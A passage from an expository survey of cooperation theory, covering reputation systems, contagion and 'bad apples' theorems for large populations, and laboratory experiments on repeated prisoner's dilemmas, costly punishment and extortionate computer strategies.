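Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, replaced the labels with graded scores. People help anyone whose score is high enough, so one misreading of a person with a high score changes nobody's behaviour, and that person's next good act repairs the score. The paper identifies four norms that stay robust when information is private and unreliable. Suppose scores run from 0 to 4, each judgment moves them by one point, and people help anyone with at least 2. Someone at the top loses help only after three bad judgments in a row. If each judgment has a 2% chance of error, three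 errors in a row happen about eight times in a million. But a defector who starts at the top also keeps receiving help after the first two refusals. Graded scores therefore let discriminators out-earn defectors only if people stay in the community long enough for defectors' scores to fall, and they require people to remember more than a label.

People can also look at several acts before they form an opinion. Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, found that this produces enough agreement to maintain cooperation if people tolerate some bad acts, a method they sum up as "look twice, forgive once". An observer who condemns only people who did wrong in both of two acts will wrongly condemn a steady cooperator once in 2,500 cases, compared with once in 50 for an observer who judges a single act.

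Pooling helps even with image scoring. If a discriminator meets people with bad scores in a share x of encounters, refusing them saves cx. Observers see two refusals in only a share x² of cases, so the discriminator loses bx² in help. Discriminators therefore out-earn unconditional cooperators when x is below c/b. They also out-earn defectors, whom observers nearly always see refuse twice. But people who refuse now and then without any reason benefit too. Someone who turns down one request in six at random saves 0.17 and loses only 0.08. Pooling therefore keeps out full-time defectors but not occasional ones, and each opinion takes twice as much observation.

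Finally, people can align their opinions by talking. Hilbe's team had some numerical evidence in 2018 that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation, according to *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction*. In Murase and Hilbe's framework, the stability of cooperation depends on how strongly opinions correlate. Public assessment is the extreme case in which everyone agrees.

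Partial alignment can be enough to rescue stern judging. Suppose that after each act, one random observer announces a judgment, and each of the others adopts it with probability one half and otherwise judges alone. With the same 2% error rate, two people then agree about 90% of the time. The payoffs with b = 3 and c = 1 are these:

| Private assessment | Good opinions | Discriminators | A rare unconditional cooperator | A rare defector |
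|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging, everyone judges alone | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Simple standing, everyone judges alone | 96% | 1.92 | 1.94 | 0.17 |
| Stern judging, half adopt a shared judgment | 89% | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.38 |

Gossip works here because it makes people agree, even when they are wrong. If the announcer misjudges Bob, those who believe the announcement refuse to help him and approve of one another for refusing, and Bob can regain his good reputation with his next good act. But everyone depends on the announcer. If the announcer lied to protect defectors, the lie would spread as easily as the truth, and discriminators would keep helping people who never help.

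## What theorems show about cooperation in large populations

A discriminator can refuse one person and help the next, but many kinds of cooperation don't allow this. If a villager stops maintaining a shared well because one neighbour has stopped, everyone else who drinks from it suffers too.

### Reciprocity in groups

Suppose a group of n people plays a repeated game. In each round, every member decides whether to contribute, which means giving up c = 1 to produce a benefit of b = 3 that the other n − 1 members share equally. With two members, this is the donation game. A strict reciprocator contributes in the first round, and after that only if all the others contributed in the previous round. Boyd and Richerson (1988) studied reciprocators of this general kind in groups formed at random from a large population.

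A single defector ends contributions after the first round, so a reciprocator gains from repetition only when all n − 1 others are reciprocators too. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population, the probability of that is xⁿ⁻¹. With δ = 0.9, each member of such a group expects another 18 after the first round. A reciprocator always pays 1 in the first round, which a defector saves. Reciprocators therefore out-earn defectors when 18xⁿ⁻¹ > 1, or

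x > (1/18)^(1/(n − 1)).

| Group size | Share of reciprocators needed | Chance that all the others are reciprocators when x = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 24% | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 49% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 73% | 1 in a billion |
| 20 | 86% | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 97% | 1 in 10⁹⁹ |

More tolerant reciprocators do only a little better. If they keep contributing as long as at most one other member defects, they need a share of 62% instead of 73% in groups of ten. But a lone defector in such a group gets a payoff of 3 in every round without contributing. Defectors therefore never disappear, and settle at about 7.5% of the population.

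A little assortment was enough to start reciprocity between pairs, where the probability r that a rare reciprocator's partner was also a reciprocator had to exceed only 1/21. In larger groups, the threshold depends on how reciprocators are grouped together. If each other member of a rare reciprocator's group is independently a reciprocator with probability r, then r has to be about 1/3 in groups of ten, which is what cooperators would need without any repetition. If instead the other members are all reciprocators with probability r and all defectors otherwise, r has to exceed only 1/21 at any group size.

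These thresholds apply to reciprocators trying to get started among defectors. Once everyone in a group is a strict reciprocator, a member who defects gains 1 and loses 18, however large the group is. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that when everyone sees everything, cooperation need not require more patience as the number of players grows. In real groups, however, people make mistakes and nobody sees everything. If each member makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, a group of ten has no mistakes in 90% of rounds, but a group of 100 has none in only 37%.

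### Contagion among strangers

Now suppose N people pair off at random in each round. They don't know who their partner is, and they see only what that partner does. After each round, the whole game continues with probability δ. A defector will probably never meet the victim again, and the victim couldn't recognise the defector anyway.

Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that everyone can still cooperate in equilibrium by following a contagion strategy, in which each player cooperates until a partner defects and then defects against everyone. If Alice defects against Bob, he defects against his next partner, who does the same, and defection spreads until nobody cooperates with Alice.

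At first, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round. Half of a population of 1,000 is defecting after nine or ten rounds, and half of a population of a million after 19 or 20. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, someone who always helps earns more than someone who never does in populations of up to about 2,000. In a population of a million, δ has to be about 0.945, which means an expected 18 rounds instead of 10. The required length grows with the logarithm of the population, so Wolitzky's condition for contagion to work is that (1 − δ) log N is small.

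A patient player who sees the first defection may prefer to keep cooperating rather than carry out the threat, because that slows the collapse of cooperation. Ellison solved this by making the punishment milder, for example by having everyone return to cooperation after a random public signal. If the punishment is just severe enough to deter the first defection, anyone who has already seen one does better by defecting.

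Accidental slips are a harder problem. Kandori acknowledged that contagion punishes innocent people and that a little noise can destroy cooperation completely. Ellison's milder version can sustain cooperation if slips are rare enough for the population's size. But even if each person slips only once in a million moves, a population of a million has about one slip per round.

### A few permanent defectors

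Ellison also noted that a single "crazy" player who always defected would defeat contagion strategies, and that it was implausible to assume a large population had none. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that the problem isn't limited to contagion strategies. Suppose each person has a small, independent chance of being a committed defector, who defects whatever happens. If people can't recognise their partners, then for any δ, the average payoff in a large enough population is close to that of universal defection in every Nash equilibrium.

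The proof compares a population that has n committed defectors with one that has n + 1. If an ordinary person in the first population imitates a committed defector, everyone else faces the same situation as in the second.

Suppose that in a donation game, each act of help adds 3 to the recipient's payoff and subtracts 1 from the helper's, and each person receives help in a share h of rounds. This share is the same for committed defectors and ordinary people because nobody can tell them apart. A committed defector earns 3h per round. Ordinary people do all the helping, so they help at least as often as they are helped and earn at most 3h − h = 2h. An ordinary person would therefore earn more by imitating a defector, unless doing so reduced the help they receive by at least a third.

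One extra defector could reduce help enough to make imitating a defector unprofitable, but only when the number of defectors is at a particular level. Under contagion, for example, the first defector makes all cooperation collapse. But nobody knows how many committed defectors there are. In a population of 10,000 where each person has a 1% chance of being one, the number is usually between 80 and 120, and no single number has a probability above about 4%. For imitation to be unprofitable, help would have to fall by about a third with each extra defector across the likely range, which would leave less than 2% of it after ten extra defectors.

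An earlier version of the paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), gives an easily calculated bound for the donation game. Ordinary people's average payoff, as a fraction of the payoff from full cooperation, is at most b/c times the probability of the most likely number of committed defectors. If b/c = 3 and each person has a 1% chance of being a committed defector, the bound is 12% in a population of 10,000 and 1.2% in a population of a million. In a population of 100, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit payoffs.

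The result depends on the number of committed defectors being unpredictable, and exceptions to this seem contrived. For example, if everyone knew that the number was even, an imitator would make it odd, and the others might be able to detect that.

People can protect themselves by dealing only with a small group, but they give up some gains from trade. In a simple case where those gains are proportional to group size, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that the best size is around 1/ε, where ε is each person's chance of being a committed defector. If ε is 1%, the best size is about 100, and roughly 37% of groups that size contain no committed defector.

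### When people recognise each other

If people can recognise their partners, each pair can treat its meetings as a separate repeated game and ignore everybody else. A committed defector then spoils only their own relationships. But any two people meet only once in N − 1 rounds on average. With b = 3 and c = 1, holding a grudge deters defection only if people expect more than (N − 1)/2 further rounds, or about 500 in a population of 1,000. If there are no committed defectors, contagion needs games of only about nine rounds in a population of that size.

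Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2021 that when people learn only from their own encounters, third parties can't close this gap by punishing those who cheated somebody else. Wolitzky reports that when each person has a small, independent chance of being a committed defector and (1 − δ)N is large, average payoffs in every equilibrium again fall close to what they would be if everyone defected.

This proof is based on how much people can learn about each other. Collective punishment fails for the reasons already given, so people have to keep track of individuals. In each round, a person learns only whether their current partner cooperated, so judging N people with any accuracy takes a number of rounds proportional to N. If people in a city of a million expect 1,000 more rounds, each will meet only about one in a thousand of the others. Any punishment that waits for enough evidence comes too late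 to matter. The result still holds if people also see the latest moves of ten or a hundred other randomly chosen people, because that number stays fixed as the population grows.

### Information per person

In these random meetings, a million people together observe a million moves per round, but each person sees only a few of them. In other settings, everyone has the same information, but too little of it. For example, people who fish the same lake may know only how many fish are left.

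Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, worked out how much information a group needs to sustain cooperation. If nobody defects by mistake, a group of any size needs only a yes-or-no signal of whether everyone cooperated, with cooperation ending after any defection. But mistakes make this signal nearly useless in a large group. Among 1,000 people who each defect by mistake 1% of the time, everyone cooperates in only about one round in 23,000, so one more defection almost never changes the signal.

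They measure information by channel capacity, C, which is the most that a round's signal can reduce uncertainty about what everyone did. If people slip independently, the average amount that they could gain by defecting in a round of any Nash equilibrium is at most a constant times

√[δC/((1 − δ)N)].

In the group game, each cooperator could gain 1 by defecting, so this expression also limits how often people cooperate. If the signal and δ stay the same while the population grows a hundredfold, the limit falls to a tenth of its size.

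Because people slip independently, information about one person is not also information about another. The signal's total information must be divided among N people, which gives the ratio C/N, so the average person's behaviour can affect the signal only slightly.

The square root comes from how chance variation grows over time. Suppose someone reviews Alice's signals over 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is about as far ahead as she looks. The tally varies randomly by about the square root of the number of rounds, so the probability that one of her moves changes the verdict is around √(1 − δ). The verdict can be worth up to about 1/(1 − δ) rounds of cooperation. Multiplying the two gives an incentive of up to about 1/√(1 − δ).

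Cooperation is therefore impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large. Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a near converse, that if the group audits members at random and announces the results, a wide range of cooperative outcomes is possible when (1 − δ)N log N/C is small enough.

Suppose the members of the group game expect about 100 more rounds and slip 1% of the time, and that anyone caught defecting in an audit loses all further benefits. Defecting saves a member 1 but puts nearly 200 at risk, so audits deter it if each member has just over a 0.5% chance of being audited each round. That requires about five audits per round in a group of 1,000 and 50 in a group of 10,000.

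The condition is much easier to meet when the amount of information grows with the population, as it does when an online marketplace keeps a rating for every seller. It is hardest to meet when the only information is a single aggregate measure for everybody, such as a market price or the pollution level in a lake.

### Why collective punishment does worse

David Hume argued that two neighbours might agree to drain a meadow, since each would know that the project would fail if they didn't do their part, but that a thousand people could never do so. Sugaya and Wolitzky treat their result on collective punishment as a formal version of this idea.

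Suppose a group can count defections but can't identify defectors, and everyone stops contributing for good once the number of defections in a single round reaches a threshold. If the threshold is low, accidental defections soon end cooperation, but if it is high, one more defection is unlikely to make a difference. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threat deters a player only if the chance that their defection brings the count up to the threshold is more than half the chance that the count reaches it without them.

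In a group of 1,000 with a 1% slip rate, about ten people defect by accident in each round. The best threshold for collective punishment is about 15 defections, which deters deliberate defection if members expect about 50 more rounds. In a group of 10,000, about 100 people defect by accident in each round, and the best threshold is about 150. Accidents very rarely reach that number, and any one member's deliberate defection is also very unlikely to be the one that brings the total to 150. Members would therefore have to expect more than ten million more rounds to be deterred. With individual punishment, 50 audits per round were enough for a group of this size whose members expected only 100 more rounds.

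According to the general theorem, when people's future payoffs all rise and fall together, the expected number of rounds has to grow almost exponentially with N to support any cooperation. More accurate counting doesn't help, because this calculation already assumes a perfect count.

Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the alternative with a cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec. The cartel monitors each member's sales and can search rule-breakers' premises and impound their syrup. Its members don't seem to fear that one cheat will start a price war.

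### Gossip

Communication can remove much of the problem, because cooperation is hindered by a lack of information. If two partners tell each other what they think of everyone else in the population before they act, a single conversation carries an amount of information proportional to the population size N. Wolitzky reports that cooperation is then possible again when (1 − δ) log N is small, the same condition as for contagion without committed defectors.

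*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* describes a simple version. Each person keeps a blacklist of people they believe have defected against an ordinary person. Partners share their lists when they meet, and everyone defects against the people listed. News of a defection spreads like a contagion, reaching half of a population of a million in about 20 rounds, but now only the defector suffers.

These simple strategies form only an approximate equilibrium, and an exact one requires a more complicated construction. One difficulty is that people need a reason to tell the truth. Ali and Miller, as reported by Wolitzky, found that people can have an incentive to report honestly on others' standing if the community shuns offenders temporarily, but not if it shuns them permanently. They also found that if each person can have only a limited number of partners, small cliques in which everyone deals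 with everyone else support the most cooperation, because news spreads fastest within them.

### Records that show the context

In an online market with millions of users, two people may trade only once and have no acquaintances in common, but they can still look up each other's records. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) studies an infinite population whose members meet at random and see only their partner's record. Members live for a random number of rounds, and newcomers replace those who die.

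A first-order record depends only on a person's own actions. In the donation game, such records can't support cooperation in a strict equilibrium, one in which anyone who acted differently would do worse. Much as with image scoring, helping improves the helper's record by the same amount whoever the partner is, so people ignore their partner's record. A good record then brings no benefit, and nobody helps. Cooperation is possible in equilibria where people are indifferent between helping and not helping, but these equilibria are fragile.

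A second-order record also shows what a person's partners did. Suppose people are in good standing if all their past meetings ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two people in good standing cooperate, and in every other meeting both defect. If Alice is in good standing and Bob is not, both defect, and Alice stays in good standing. If she defects against Carol, who is also in good standing, the defection is one-sided and Alice loses her good standing.

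Observers don't need to know Bob's reputation, which standing and stern judging require, because Bob's own defection shows that Alice's was justified. The drawback is that Carol loses her standing too, since her record also contains a one-sided meeting. The loss doesn't spread to her later partners, who defect along with her and so keep their own standing. Clark and colleagues proved that second-order records can support nearly full cooperation when lives are long and errors rare, using a refinement that bases each decision on only some of the past rounds.

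First-order records can sustain cooperation in some other prisoner's dilemmas. T − R must be smaller than P − S, the same condition under which a fixed concern for others produced conditional cooperation. In addition, either the temptation to defect must be small or the loss from being exploited must be very large.

They also work if people can walk away from a partner, provided that walking away leaves both with more than an exploited cooperator gets but no more than they would get from mutual defection. People punish partners with bad records by walking away, and only defections count against a person's record. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a partner who is about to cooperate, so the record needn't distinguish good reasons for leaving from bad ones. Clark and colleagues connect this to a debate about whether human cooperation depends on punishing cheats or just on avoiding them.

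Cooperation that relies on players' records depends on who controls those records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024) models players who can erase signals from their own records. If one action is always best in a single round, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma, players who live long enough choose it almost all the time. A long life would normally make a good reputation more valuable, but here it also gives players more opportunity to choose what their records show.

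Records that expire can also fail to sustain cooperation. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see only a borrower's last few transactions. A borrower whose only default is about to drop off the record is as good a risk as anyone, so lenders lend to them. This effectively shortens the record by one transaction, and the same argument applies to each shorter record until nothing is left. Lending is possible again if lenders learn only whether a borrower defaulted at some point during the period the record covers.

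### Partnerships that either side can leave

People can also cooperate in an unlimited population without records or gossip if they can stay with a partner who treats them well. Suppose everyone has a partner, and after each round both partners survive with probability 0.99 or both die. Survivors may stay or leave, and those who leave find new partners immediately, but the new partners know nothing about their past. Let b = 2 and c = 1, so that mutual cooperation gives each partner 1 and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 1 more.

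If new partners cooperated at once, a cheat could defect, leave and do the same to the next partner, earning 2 in every round. To deter this, starting again must reduce a player's payoff. One solution is for new partners to defect for the first T rounds and then cooperate as long as both live, with either leaving if the other breaks this pattern.

Someone in an established partnership expects 100 more rounds, counting the current one, and so earns 100 by cooperating. A cheat earns 2 now, then survives with probability 0.99 and has to start again:

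| Opening rounds without cooperation | Value of a new partnership | Value of cheating | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 2 + 0.99 × 99 = 100.01 | 100 |
| 2 | 98.01 | 2 + 0.99 × 98.01 = 99.03 | 100 |

Two opening rounds are enough to deter cheating, while one falls just short. The average lifetime payoff is then 98.01, or 0.98 per round. (Wolitzky's formula gives about 0.97, which is the value of a new partnership after allowing for the 1% chance of dying first.) The payoff lost per round to building trust falls towards zero as lives get longer, regardless of population size.

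Other costs at the start of a relationship can serve the same purpose, such as the expensive gifts and wedding rings Wolitzky mentions. On platforms where people can rejoin under a new name, newcomers may have to cooperate with established members who sometimes defect against them. Ghosh and Ray showed that committed defectors can also help. If some of the people looking for partners are committed defectors, but not too many, leaving a good partner is risky enough for new partners to cooperate from the start.

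A new pair can free-ride on the waiting period. If everyone else waits two rounds, the pair can agree to cooperate at once and both will keep the agreement, because a cheat would still have to wait two rounds with the next partner. But if every pair did this, cheating would go unpunished and cooperation would collapse.

### From equilibria to evolving populations

Proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't explain how a population reaches it. Wolitzky calls this the "missing choreographer" problem, a phrase from Bowles and Gintis, and knows of no work on whether it gets worse in larger groups playing repeated games. The thresholds for group reciprocity suggest that it can get worse with size.

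The impossibility theorems carry over to evolution more readily. In a very large population whose members play in communities of N, any mix of strategies that selection holds steady is a Nash equilibrium, provided every strategy keeps appearing. The theorems' limits on cooperation therefore apply to that mix. Mutation or stubbornness can supply the committed defectors. The limits don't apply to populations that keep cycling or to ones in which only a few strategies arise. They also don't contradict the simulations in which larger populations cooperated more, because players in those simulations had the same partner throughout a long game.

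The positive results need more care because equilibrium and selection can depend on different comparisons. Take a community of 1,000 that follows the contagion strategy, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and suppose that Alice never helps. She earns about 18.9 in total, but would have earned 20 by cooperating, so defecting leaves her worse off. However, the collapse in cooperation she causes reduces her neighbours' earnings to about 12.6 each. If people copy the most successful member of their own community, they copy Alice. Contagion can resist defectors only if selection also compares different communities, because most cooperators then live in communities where cooperation has not collapsed.

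Punishment aimed at individuals avoids this problem by leaving the defector worse off than the neighbours. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, reached a similar condition without assuming selection. They proved that when some people may be committed defectors, cooperation fails in large populations if a defector always earns more than the population average, by an amount that grows with the number of people who act differently. In the replicator dynamics, a strategy's growth also depends on how its payoff compares with the population average.

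People who recognise their partners in the prisoner's dilemma can refuse to help a defector while helping each other, which pushes the defector's payoff below the average. In a public goods game where members can send each other money, contributors can reward one another, but this only moves money among them, with a little lost in each transfer. Someone who contributes nothing and sends no money still enjoys the public good and earns more than the average, so voluntary rewards can't sustain contributions in a large population. Contributions can be sustained if the group can fine people who don't contribute.

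## What experiments with people show

Experimenters can test these models by paying people to play the games. In the standard design, two strangers at computers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for small sums, knowing the probability δ that each round will be followed by another. When the game ends, they start again with new partners.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers that used this design or single-round games. The data cover 2,415 people, 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, and 157,170 choices. To compare games, Dal Bó and Fréchette use two ratios. The first is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, divided by the gain from mutual cooperation. The second is what a cooperator loses against a defector, divided by the same gain. The percentages below are their estimates of how many people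 cooperate in the first round of a game when both ratios are one half, as in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The last two columns give the expected totals in the 15th game if everyone who cooperates plays tit-for-tat and everyone else always defects.

| δ | First game | 7th game | 15th game | Tit-for-tat would earn | Always-defect would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% | −0.37 | 0.59 |
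| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% | 15.2 | 2.4 |

In their first game, people pay little attention to the chance of another round, δ. With experience, they cooperate less where cooperators would earn less than defectors, and more where cooperators would earn more. At δ = 0.5, where the two would earn the same, the level of cooperation hardly changes.

### When cooperation takes hold

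Reciprocity can be an equilibrium in this game whenever δ exceeds 1/3, but people often fail to reach it. In the 7th game, 49% of people cooperated in treatments where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% in the others. Cooperation rates varied widely among the treatments where it could be an equilibrium.

One of the two best predictors of cooperation is how likely a partner must be to reciprocate for cooperating to pay better than always defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate this threshold, which in the donation game equals the share of tit-for-tat players needed for tit-for-tat to spread among defectors. When the threshold is above one half, people cooperate about as rarely as in single-round games. Below one half, cooperation rises as the threshold falls. In a treatment with δ = 0.875 and a threshold of 5%, 86% of people cooperated. Cooperation was very low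 in a treatment with δ = 0.75 and a threshold of 80%, where an exploited cooperator lost eight times the gain from mutual cooperation.

People also learn from the partners they happen to meet. Someone is 12 percentage points more likely to open a game with cooperation if their last partner did so, and 6 points more likely if their last game lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. Two groups that start close to the required level of confidence can therefore diverge, as populations on either side of tit-for-tat's threshold do under the replicator dynamics.

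A known last round reduces cooperation, though less than the theory predicts. Experienced players tend to cooperate early and stop near the end. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) found that initial cooperation depends significantly on the game's parameters, contrary to the theory.

### The rules people follow

To identify people's strategies, researchers either ask them for a complete plan or estimate which mixture of strategies best fits their moves. With both methods, they find mainly always-defect, tit-for-tat and "grim", a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. In the Dal Bó and Fréchette survey, these three account for most players in 15 of 17 treatments. Few people cooperate unconditionally, and hardly anyone plays win-stay, lose-shift, which did well in simulations.

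The mix of strategies people choose changes with δ. In one experiment, people submitted plans for a game with a large temptation to defect. At δ = 0.5, 53% chose always-defect and 5% chose tit-for-tat. At δ = 0.9, with the same payoffs, 14% chose always-defect and 39% chose tit-for-tat.

Some researchers doubt that people follow fixed rules at all. Breitmoser argued that most people randomise after the first round, and Backhaus and Breitmoser (2018), in *God does not play dice, but do we?*, later challenged the idea of fixed rules using 145,000 decisions from repeated games. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five simple strategies (the three above, unconditional cooperation, and a tit-for-tat that opens with defection) exactly match 84% of play by experienced participants in games that last more than one round, and 79% in those that last more than two.

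The first of these figures is weak evidence, because someone who tossed a coin for every move would match at least one of the five strategies in three quarters of two-round games. In three-round games, a player would match one 47% of the time if both players tossed coins, so the 79% is harder to attribute to chance. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) reviewed experiments on reciprocity and concluded that the models are good at describing when people cooperate but are less successful at predicting which strategies they use.

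Accidents change the strategies people choose. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) ran a noisy version of the game with 384 people. In most treatments, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8 and showed both players only the resulting moves. At that rate, at least one choice is reversed in 23% of rounds, so two grim players would soon stop cooperating for good. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, 47% of people in the version without noise used tit-for-tat or a more patient strategy, such as waiting for two or three defections before retaliating. With noise, the figure was 74%. Tit-for-tat became less common, so the whole increase came from the more patient strategies. This agrees with the proofs that strict retaliation does badly when players make mistakes.

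When experimenters also revealed which move the partner had intended, most people responded to the intention and overlooked the accident.

### Punishment that costs the punisher

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can punish a defector only by defecting. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues added a harsher option. The 104 participants played repeated games with δ = 0.75, and each played 79 rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit ($0.10) and gave the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in the other. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. Some participants could also punish, paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

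| Units a cooperator gives the partner | Punishment available | Cooperation | Punishment | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 21% | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 43% | – | 0.86 |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

The last column follows from the frequencies of the moves. Cooperation adds 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, defection adds nothing because it moves a unit from one player to the other, and punishment destroys 5. A few punishments therefore cancel the gains from many extra acts of cooperation. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average payoffs with and without punishment.

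Among people who could punish, earnings were not correlated with how often someone cooperated or defected, but they were strongly negatively correlated with how often someone punished. In the first version of the experiment, none of the five highest earners ever punished. High earners tended to respond to a defection by defecting in return, much as tit-for-tat does, while low earners tended to punish, so the difference in earnings was not simply due to punishers meeting worse partners. Punishment often led to more punishment and rarely restored cooperation.

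The result applies to pairs, who can already discipline each other by withholding help. Under the theorems, fines can play a larger role in large groups. Dreber and colleagues also acknowledge that punishment might raise average earnings in longer games or in games with different payoffs.

### Strategy or concern for the partner

A selfish player helps a tit-for-tat partner as reliably as a friend would, so moves alone do not reveal motives. Reuben and Suetens (2012) addressed this problem by letting each player choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. People cooperated more when the game might continue. Very few cooperated in the last round, even when they knew their partner was cooperating.

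Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) had participants play both repeated games and the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Generosity in the dictator game predicted cooperation in the repeated games only where mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When asked about their motives, most players said they were mainly trying to earn the most points in the long run. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from these and similar studies that people cooperate in repeated games mainly for strategic reasons. Concern for others seems to matter more where helping does not increase a person's own earnings.

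### People against extortionate programs

People who only wanted to earn as much as possible would give in to an extortioner whose demands still left them better off. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested this with 60 biology students. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program but knew only that they had "an opponent". The payoffs T, R, P and S were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and €0.

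The strongly extortionate program defected first and made sure that its earnings exceeded €0.10 by three times as much as the student's did. The strongly generous program cooperated first and made sure that its earnings fell short of €0.30 by three times as much as the student's did. Against either program, students earned the most by always cooperating, and they gained a third of a cent for each extra cent that their cooperation gave the program. Sixteen students faced each of these two programs, and the rest faced milder versions.

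| | Strongly extortionate program | Strongly generous program |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation, first three rounds | 31% | 31% |
| Students' cooperation, last three rounds | 33% | 85% |
| Program's average payoff per round | €0.19 | €0.24 |
| Student's average payoff per round | €0.13 | €0.28 |
| What full cooperation would earn a student | €0.19 | €0.30 |

The extortionate program earned more than its partners, and the generous one earned less than its partners. But the generous program earned more than the extortionate one, because students cooperated with it far more. Pooling the strong and mild versions of each, Hilbe and colleagues found that the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The proofs give the same ranking for a different reason. They include what extortioners earn from one another, whereas in this experiment extortioners never met.

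Cooperating 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner cost a student €0.011 per round and the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues regard this refusal to cooperate as a form of costly punishment.

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the results. Selfish learners should learn to cooperate equally with both programs. People who also want equal payoffs should learn to cooperate only with the generous one, because cooperating with the extortioner widens the gap in payoffs. In the simulations, selfish learners came to cooperate with both programs, while fair-minded learners, like the students, cooperated fully only with the generous one. They infer that concern for fairness shapes how people learn in pairs. With the milder programs, where full cooperation creates less inequality, the difference in the students'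 cooperation was smaller (40% against 65%) and not statistically significant.

Simple reciprocity could explain much of the same pattern. Across all versions, students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who stuck to those two rates would cooperate about 33% of the time with the strong extortioner and 65% with the strongly generous program. The students averaged 30% and 70% over the whole game. Reciprocity would therefore produce most of the gap between the two averages, even if students never compared payoffs. But it doesn't explain why cooperation with the generous program kept rising to 85%. More than half of the students also said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

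### When people know that the partner is a program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the same two strong programs. They told half the students that their opponent was a computer, and ran games of 60 and 500 rounds. Each of the eight conditions had 32 students.

The difference in cooperation disappeared only when people knew that they faced a computer and also played 500 rounds, although McAvoy and colleagues mention only the first condition. Under both conditions, people cooperated with the extortionate program 68% of the time and with the generous one 65% of the time. On a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 3, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 and the generous one 2.26. In games of 60 rounds, informed students still cooperated more with the generous program.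 Uninformed students did so even after 500 rounds.

Time and knowledge seem to remove different obstacles to cooperation. People need many rounds to discover that cooperation pays because the programs choose some of their moves at random. In the long games, informed students raised their cooperation with the extortioner from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Uninformed students had just as long to learn, so lack of experience can't explain why they resisted cooperating.

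Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine than from a person. But people who know they face a program may also assume that its strategy is fixed, which makes it pointless to hold out for a better deal. With a human partner, refusing might be a tactic to get a better deal later. The experiment does not separate this strategic motive from a dislike of unfairness. Doing so would require telling people that their partner is a person committed to a fixed strategy.

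Human extortioners have mixed success. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners out-earned their partners but earned less than generous players did, unless the experimenters added a €10 bonus. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort each other. They succeed when extortion is part of an equilibrium, and otherwise cooperation breaks down.

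Unequal power makes extortion easier. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group had more power than the others, and in one treatment could replace a partner, which made it harder for partners to resist. The 13 who used their power to extort averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who did not. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

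### Strangers and reputations

Contagion strategies, which answer any defection by defecting against everyone, can in theory sustain cooperation among thousands of anonymous strangers. Duffy and Ochs (2009) rematched people at random after every round in groups of 6 and 14, with δ = 0.9 and payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Contagion could have supported cooperation in both group sizes. But after a little experience, people in groups of both sizes cooperated only about as often as in single-round games, while fixed pairs playing the same game cooperated more and more often.

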